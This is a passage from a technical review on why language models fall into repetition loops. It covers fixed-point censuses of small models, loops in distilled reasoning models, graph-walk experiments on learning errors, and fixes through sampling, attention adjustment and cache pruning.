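Each model runs from 96 random starts. φ is the share of starts that end at a fixed point, a token that then repeats forever. The modal share is the share of starts that end at the most common endpoint, whether or not the model stays there. A model counts as a funnel if both scores are at least 0.30, and as having no fixed-point structure if φ is at most 0.10. Eight of the 17 models were funnels, and they came from seven families with five different training corpora. Every model kept its class when Vera Zúñiga redrew the starts.

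Several of the models were trained on the same corpus, the Pile. RWKV and Mamba are recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the text instead of attending back to it. Pythia and GPT-Neo are transformers from the same laboratory.

| Model | φ | Modal share | Most common endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160M | 0.432 | 0.432 | newline |
| GPT-Neo, 125M | 0.052 | 0.464 | "side" |
| RWKV, 169M | 0.000 | 0.474 | newline |
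| Mamba, 130M | 0.000 | 0.573 | "The" |
| Pythia, 410M | 0.458 | 0.453 | newline |
| RWKV, 430M | 0.010 | 0.521 | "time" |
| Mamba, 370M | 0.010 | 0.823 | "first" |

Only Pythia is a funnel. Scale doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia remained a funnel from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo had no fixed points from 125 million to 2.7 billion. The distinction between transformers and recurrent networks doesn't fully explain it either, since GPT-Neo is a transformer but behaves like the recurrent networks.

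The larger GPT-Neo models make the contrast sharper. Their most common endpoint is the newline, as in Pythia, and they reach it from 54% and 59% of starts, more often than most of the Pythia models do. But they don't stay on it, and their φ is 0.000 and 0.036. Vera Zúñiga summarizes this as

φ ≈ (share of starts that reach the main endpoint) × (whether that endpoint follows itself)

and suggests that the corpus sets the first factor and something in the network the second.

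The second half of that suggestion has better support than the first. Six of the seven Pythia and GPT-Neo models end mostly at the newline. With RWKV and Mamba included, only seven of eleven do, and the other four each end at a different word, so the corpus evidently doesn't determine where a model ends up either.

Pythia also comes in a version trained on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. For the 410-million-parameter model, φ was 0.458 with the full Pile and 0.427 with the deduplicated copy, a difference of three starts out of 96. Vera Zúñiga points out that the comparison is confounded, because the deduplicated corpus has about 207 billion tokens and the model trained on about 300 billion, so it trained on much of the text twice. The comparison also doesn't test the argument of Li and colleagues, since removing duplicate documents leaves the repeated words within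 each remaining document.

The inflow test gave evidence against Fu and colleagues' explanation. The models seem to drift towards common tokens, whatever their inflow. The main endpoint ranked in the top tenth of all tokens by inflow in 12 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, but common words tend to have high inflow. When Vera Zúñiga compared each endpoint with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, its inflow was unusually high in only one model, and its median rank was at the 32nd percentile, where chance would give the 50th. Tests on Spanish and Korean text gave even lower ranks, while a test on Japanese text gave a high rank.

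### How far the census reaches

The census compares existing models, so it can't refute an experiment that changed the training and measured the result. Models trained on the same corpus can still differ in tokenizer, optimizer, training schedule and data order, and any of these might determine whether a model follows a newline with another newline. Because Pythia is the only funnel among the families trained on the Pile, the split may also reflect something specific to Pythia.

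The two-token window is a more serious restriction. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, widened it to 16 tokens, and φ fell to zero in four of six models. The two-token test cannot detect self-reinforcement or a 14-token loop like the South Crater sentence.

The models in the census also had no prompt. Placing the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents before the text raised φ from 0.214 to 0.979 in Falcon3-1B and lowered it from 0.427 to 0.016 in the deduplicated Pythia. Vera Zúñiga tested six models this way, and φ rose almost to one in two of them and fell almost to zero in the other four. A model's class therefore describes how it responds to a bare two-token fragment, and nobody has shown that it predicts rep-n in ordinary output.

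### From learned copying to actual loops

Within these limits, the census is consistent with the training experiments, which also suggest that repetition in the training data explains part of the behaviour, namely why transformers copy at all. Copying helps a model predict text that repeats its names and terms, and induction heads don't form without enough of that text.

Whether a model that can copy gets stuck in a loop depends on factors other than its training data. GPT-2 Large usually looped under greedy decoding, but hardly ever did when Holtzman and colleagues sampled from its 40 most likely tokens. The training data and weights were the same in both cases, so the data is a poor explanation of what starts or ends a particular loop, though it may well explain why the model tends to continue one.

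Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the effect of architecture, so it is still unclear how much the network's design adds to repetition. A good test would be to train the Pythia and GPT-Neo designs on the same six parts of their sorted Wikitext, with the same tokenizer and schedule. The difference between the designs at equal levels of repetition in the training data would show the effect of architecture, and the change within each design as that level rises would show the effect of the data.

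## Why reasoning models loop

A reasoning model works through a problem in a long chain of thought before it answers. Loops had become less common as developers fine-tuned models for chat, but they returned with reasoning models. Microsoft's Phi-4 chat model barely looped on competition mathematics, while the reasoning version looped in 43% of its answers under greedy decoding. Pipis, Garg and colleagues report this in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, which is mainly about how such loops begin.

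Looping has returned in reasoning models partly because their outputs are longer. If a model had a 0.5% chance of entering a loop in every 1,000 tokens, it would loop in about 0.25% of 500-token answers but 14% of 30,000-token chains. By design, chains of thought also restate the question, check earlier results and start again after a mistake, so a model trained on them learns many ways to return to an earlier point.

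### Students that loop more than their teachers

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. For each problem they sampled 20 answers at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. The table gives the percentage of looping answers under greedy decoding for six of the models, and the percentage under a looser criterion for comparison.

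| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 76 | 89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 49 | 74 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 37 | 64 |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30 | 84 |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 49 |

The team read answers that only the looser criterion had caught and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept reusing one algebraic expression. Detecting loops in mathematics requires a strict criterion because correct derivations also contain a lot of repetition.

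The two OpenThinker3 models learned to reason from text written by a teacher model, QwQ-32B (distillation). A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop just as often. The smaller student looped in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%, so most of the student's loops must come from errors in what it learned. The comparison doesn't show what those errors are or why the teacher loops.

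Looping is also more common on harder problems. The problems were ranked by how often a model solved them at a temperature of 0.8. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the 20 easiest.

Unlike the other models, the Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then got stuck repeating sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." A model has to solve the problem to get stuck there, so this happened more often on easy ones. This means some loops in a chain of thought are not caused by a failure to find the next step.

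### When the backward step is easier to learn

To see how learning errors could cause loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers to walk through graphs. Each graph has a start node that leads to a root, and five branches run from the root to five end points, one of which is the goal. The model reads a list of all the connections, with the nodes randomly labeled, then writes a walk from the start to the goal.

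In the training walks, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The jump is easy to learn because it always leads to the same node. Moving forward along a branch is also easy to learn because there is only one way to go. But at the root, the model has to work out which of five branches ends at the goal, which is known to be very hard for transformers to learn.

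Suppose the model can't tell the branches apart. Each is correct in a fifth of the training examples, so the best the model can do is split the 0.7 equally and give each branch 0.14. The jump back still has a probability of 0.3, which makes it the most likely single step. The walk then goes back and forth between the start and the root forever under greedy decoding, although the training walks usually moved forward.

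In general, if the easy step has probability p and the model confuses the right step with others, n options in all, the easy step wins when

p > (1 − p) / n

Three confusable options are enough when p is 0.3, but it takes ten when p is 0.1. The researchers call this risk aversion, but it can arise without a preference for safe steps, as long as the model spreads its probability over the steps it can't distinguish.

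A transformer can also read the walk so far, which might let it detect that it is repeating steps. The trained 85-million-parameter model mostly failed to use this information. Under greedy decoding, it moved back and forth between the start and the root and reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with an expected 20% for choosing a branch at random.

When the team shortened the branches, the same network learned to choose correctly and stopped looping under greedy decoding. The loops returned when the team made the network smaller. On the short graphs, a two-layer model went back from the root to the start an average of 10 times per walk, and a one-layer model did so 53 times. The small models spread probability over the branches, and they also overestimated the probability of jumping back to the start, which should have been 0.3.

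OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a problem about pairing twelve letters into six two-letter words. It kept restating the question and the fact that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order, but never worked out which pairings would put G in the last word. The team cut the text off where the final loop began and had both the student and teacher models continue it five times with greedy decoding. Only the student looped, and it did so every time.

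They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and asked GPT-5 which ones contained a key insight. GPT-5 found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations and 1 of the student's 50. The teacher evidently gave productive steps far more probability, as expected from the graph task. But this test covered only one problem, and nobody has listed the steps available to a real model at such a point or measured their probabilities.

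### Repeating a mistake after each restart

Loops also appeared in the graph task when no step was hard to learn. In this version, the training walk picks one of the five branches at random, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if it has missed the goal. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2, and the trained model's probabilities were off by only roughly 0.05.

These small errors did harm mainly because they persisted from one visit to the next. If they had changed, the top choice would have changed too. Instead, the model's top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the root, so greedy decoding kept choosing a branch that had already failed. On average, the model visited the most visited branch in a walk 11.84 times, and it reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

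Self-reinforcement, in which taking a branch makes the model more likely to take it again, cannot fully explain this. The team looked at the model's second choice, which greedy decoding never takes, and found that it was the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Ranking the options randomly on each visit would give about 20%. The errors must therefore come at least partly from what the model had learned.

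When the training walks slightly favoured unvisited branches, the model no longer looped under greedy decoding. This suggests that training on examples where a failed attempt is followed by a new approach could help with looping in real models.

The two kinds of error can also combine, as in a version with ten branches. The training walk takes the correct branch with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125, and it never tries the other five. At first the model can't distinguish the branches. Once it has followed a wrong one and come back, it can recognize that branch, and the best estimate of its probability is 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so the branch that just failed is now the most likely choice. Greedy decoding reached the goal in only 15% of cases.

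OpenThinker3-1.5B repeated a mistake in this way when asked to count the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once. It made an error about the sum of the digits, reached a contradiction, started again, and made the same error several more times. When each model continued from the first contradiction at a temperature of 0.7, the teacher corrected the error in all 50 samples and the student in 19 of 50.

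### From a first repeat to a lasting loop

These errors explain how a model can start repeating a step, but they don't by themselves explain why the repetition becomes more probable, as it did for OpenThinker3-1.5B in both examples. In the basic graph task, the probability of jumping back stayed near 0.3 no matter how many times the model had already jumped back.

Pipis and colleagues then changed one training example in a thousand to a walk that bounced between the start and the root forever. The model's probability of jumping back still began near 0.3, but it rose towards 1 as the loop went on.

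A perfect predictor would do the same. After k returns from the root, it has to decide whether it is reading an ordinary walk, which would produce that many returns with probability 0.3ᵏ, or one of the rare looping examples, which always would. The chance of a looping example is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.3ᵏ)

The probability of another return is then about 0.50 after five returns and above 0.99 after ten. A tiny share of looping text can therefore barely affect ordinary output but dominate it once a model has repeated itself a few times.

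The team suggests that the occasional highly repetitive document in a model's pretraining text could have this effect. If so, self-reinforcement in the repeated-sentence experiment may partly be a sensible inference from rare examples. But the share of looping examples needed depends on the task. The team produced the effect with 1% looping examples in the version where the model chose a branch at random.

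A better model can also loop when it continues a text that already repeats itself. In the divisibility problem, the student eventually got past its first mistake, then got stuck listing sums of three digits. The teacher had easily got past the first mistake, but when it continued from the student's list with greedy decoding, it looped in all five attempts. The difference could come from the repetition in the text or from the particular step. Repeating the test without the repeated lines would distinguish between these explanations.

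### What a higher temperature can fix

Raising the temperature removed most loops in the AIME tests. The graph task shows why this helps but doesn't cure looping. The table shows the effect of different temperatures on a model that assigns probability 0.3 to the jump back and 0.14 to each of the five branches.

| Temperature | Jumps back | Takes any branch | Takes the right branch |
|---|---|---|---|
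| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 52% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 14% |

Randomness gets the model out of the loop, but usually onto a wrong branch. At any temperature, the right branch gets at most one sixth of the probability, because the model hasn't learned which branch is right.

The drawback is extra length. The team trained a model on walks that sometimes explored wrong branches, which taught it to recover from them. At temperature 1, its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. When the model had only small errors to overcome, as with the randomly chosen branches, its walks were no longer than they should have been. OpenThinker3's chains also stayed longer than its teacher's at high temperatures, which suggests that not all of its errors are small.

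Temperature also affects how easily a model leaves a loop. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output at a temperature of 0.6, using pure sampling, which always leaves a chance of escape. But 53 of 360 answers from Qwen3-4B and 40 of 360 from Llama-3.1-8B looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit. At temperature 1, the counts were 24 and 0. Under top-p sampling, a lower temperature can also make it easier for a position to lock. If a temperature of 0.7 is applied before a top-p threshold of 0.9, a loop token with an original probability of 0.823 is already the only candidate.

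Penalizing repetition is an alternative, but it can make reasoning less accurate. The DRY sampler, which penalizes long verbatim matches, lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations often reuse expressions. Loops differ from derivations more in how often they repeat something than in how long the repeated text is. Chen and Wang replaced DRY's main term with one that grows with the number of times the same continuation has already occurred, and accuracy returned to its normal level. In a separate test on structured output, only 1 of 1,800 answers looped until it reached the output limit.

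### Going in circles before the words repeat

In the letter problem, the student explained in several ways that the letters were in order before it began repeating one sentence. Duan, Pang and colleagues found in *Circular Reasoning* that loops often start this way. They wrote 700 problems meant to provoke loops, including long division to hundreds of digits, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes, and told the models not to skip any steps.

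The table gives the percentage of answers with numerical loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, and the percentage with statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the closed ones at their default settings.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1 | 37.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 27.8 | 13.4 |
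| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, without | 6.7 | 0.0 |

Numerical loops were common in every kind of open model, reasoning or not. Statement loops were rare outside reasoning models, which fits the idea that these loops come from restating and rechecking. The rates are a poor guide to everyday use, since the same models looped in at most 10% of their answers to the 2025 AIME problems.

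Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME results. But in their data, the looping rate of the R1-Distill-Qwen models fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. The Qwen3 models stayed between 27% and 31% at all three sizes, and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer version of R1 looped in only 15% of its answers. It may well be that larger models loop less within a family, but that training explains more of the difference between families. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also reports fewer loops in larger models. It counts a loop when a failed AIME attempt keeps resuming from a step the model has already rejected, even if the wording changes.

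To compare meanings, Duan and colleagues averaged the model's final-layer activity over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups. In the statement loops they plotted, the sequence of groups began to cycle while the wording was still changing. Many of these sentences began with words like "But", "Wait" and "Maybe", as the model generated doubts about its last attempt and then repeated it.

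They then built an early warning from this. A classifier gives each sentence i a score xᵢ for how much its activity resembles that of a loop, and a running total adds up the excess over a normal level r:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the wording repeated. It also went off in 24% to 34% of normal answers. If 5% of answers loop, only about one in eight alarms would be correct at the rates for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (76% of loops caught, 28% false alarms). Models therefore often go in circles before a loop, but they can also do so for a long time and recover.

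A reasoning model can ruin its answer by repeating the same ideas, even when the wording changes. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes three models trained to reason before reviewing stories. Of 4,007 failed outputs, 88.6% contained such loops in the reasoning. About 96% of the loops occurred under three criteria that called for a list, and the models tended to loop on the same criteria. Whether a loop starts seems to depend more on the task and the story than on the model family.

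### Attention to the start and the latest text

Duan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models stay in loops because of how their attention is distributed. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, most attention went to the first tokens, which are attention sinks, and to the latest 128 tokens, so a plot of attention over the whole text is V-shaped. In ordinary writing, the latest tokens contain new material. Once a loop has filled them with copies, the model draws mostly on its own repetition, which makes another copy more likely.

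The V-shaped attention pattern also appears in normal text, so it can't cause looping by itself. The content of the recent text is different in a loop. Duan and colleagues also blame an earlier shift of attention towards words such as "Wait", which received an unusually large share just before repetition began. But these words were also unusually frequent at that point, which would increase their share of attention anyway.

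*LoopGuard*, which deletes stored entries for repeated text, provides a causal test of this account. If a loop depends on copies in the recent part of the V-shaped attention pattern, removing them should end it. Deleting them prevented nearly all persistent loops. Keeping only the first and latest tokens, which forces the model into the V-shaped pattern, did not help.

Pruning the memory works much better when it is triggered by signs of a loop. When Xu, Wu and colleagues pruned continually, 79.8% of answers still looped, despite 12.5 interventions per answer. Pruning whenever the model had been very confident for several tokens reduced this to 35.4%. The full method, which also checks that the text is repetitive, reduced it to 1.3% with 4.8 interventions per answer. It did not harm question answering over long documents, scoring 53.6, compared with 50.5 for the unaltered model.

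They also explain why attention can stay fixed on a loop. With rotary position embeddings, the score between two tokens depends on their vectors and the distance between them. If the vectors repeat every P tokens, then

score(t, i) ≈ score(t − P, i − P)

because the distance is the same on both sides. Each cycle therefore attends to the one before it in the same pattern and collects nearly the same information. The argument assumes that the vectors already repeat, so it concerns staying in a loop, not entering one. Duan and colleagues provide some support for the assumption. When they compared the same token in successive cycles, the similarity of its vectors approached 1 as the loop continued.

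This is good evidence that recent copies sustain a loop, but it comes from two models, each with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the prompts didn't involve mathematical reasoning. In one set of prompts, the user asked for a strictly formatted list of every name in a long news text. In the other, the user told the model to draft an interpretation, correct it, expand it and repeat, so running to the length limit was partly following instructions.

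### Shifting attention in newer models

In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the attention account on five reasoning models, including the recent Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash. They changed how much attention text received instead of deleting it. When a classifier detected excessive reflection or looping, they restored the usual balance of attention between the prompt and the output, and reduced attention to words that received a larger share in the output than in the prompt.

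On prompts designed to cause endless reasoning, the average loop rate fell from 37.0% to 27.2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points, so the change didn't work simply by damaging the models. The loop rate fell by 16 points in each of two R1-distilled models, but only from 28.8% to 26.4% in Qwen3.6-27B.

Attention thus seems to contribute to these loops, though most of them continued after the adjustment. The adjustment may be too crude to remove the feedback, or other parts of the model may keep the loops going without that feedback. The main results also lack a comparison with an equally large but arbitrary change to attention. The team did not use spontaneous loops because it considered them too rare to collect in large numbers.

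The classifier's estimate usually rose long before any repetition. On questions with a missing premise, it gave excessive reflection and looping a combined probability of 50% after about 450 tokens on average, while repetition began at about 4,450. This agrees with the finding that reasoning becomes circular in meaning before the text repeats. However, the classifier may have been detecting unanswerable questions rather than approaching loops.

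Current models still loop. Chen and Wang found loops in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and Lazaridis and colleagues saw what they call doom looping in the two largest Gemma 4 models when they allowed answers of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The 31B model spent thousands of tokens on the title of one television episode, and it kept looping even after writing "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly". The closed models in these experiments date from 2025, so the experiments don't measure how often the strongest models of late 2026 loop.

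Editing neurons in those Gemma models reduced exact loops but mostly replaced them with endless self-correction. Preventing repetition doesn't supply a missing fact, just as raising the temperature doesn't give the graph model information about which branch is right. An edit aimed at self-correction in the 26B model removed late loops but caused failures on prompts that had worked before, probably because the model also needs self-correction to check its answers.

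Some developers now train models to avoid the token that starts a loop. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a short training stage that uses the model's own looping answers. At the token where a loop begins, the model learns to prefer other tokens to which it already assigned a plausible probability, while a constraint limits changes to its other predictions. This should work well where a good alternative was nearly as likely as the repeat. If the model can't distinguish the right alternative from the others, the training may only replace an exact loop with a longer search. Researchers could check for this by measuring accuracy and answer length along with the loop rate.
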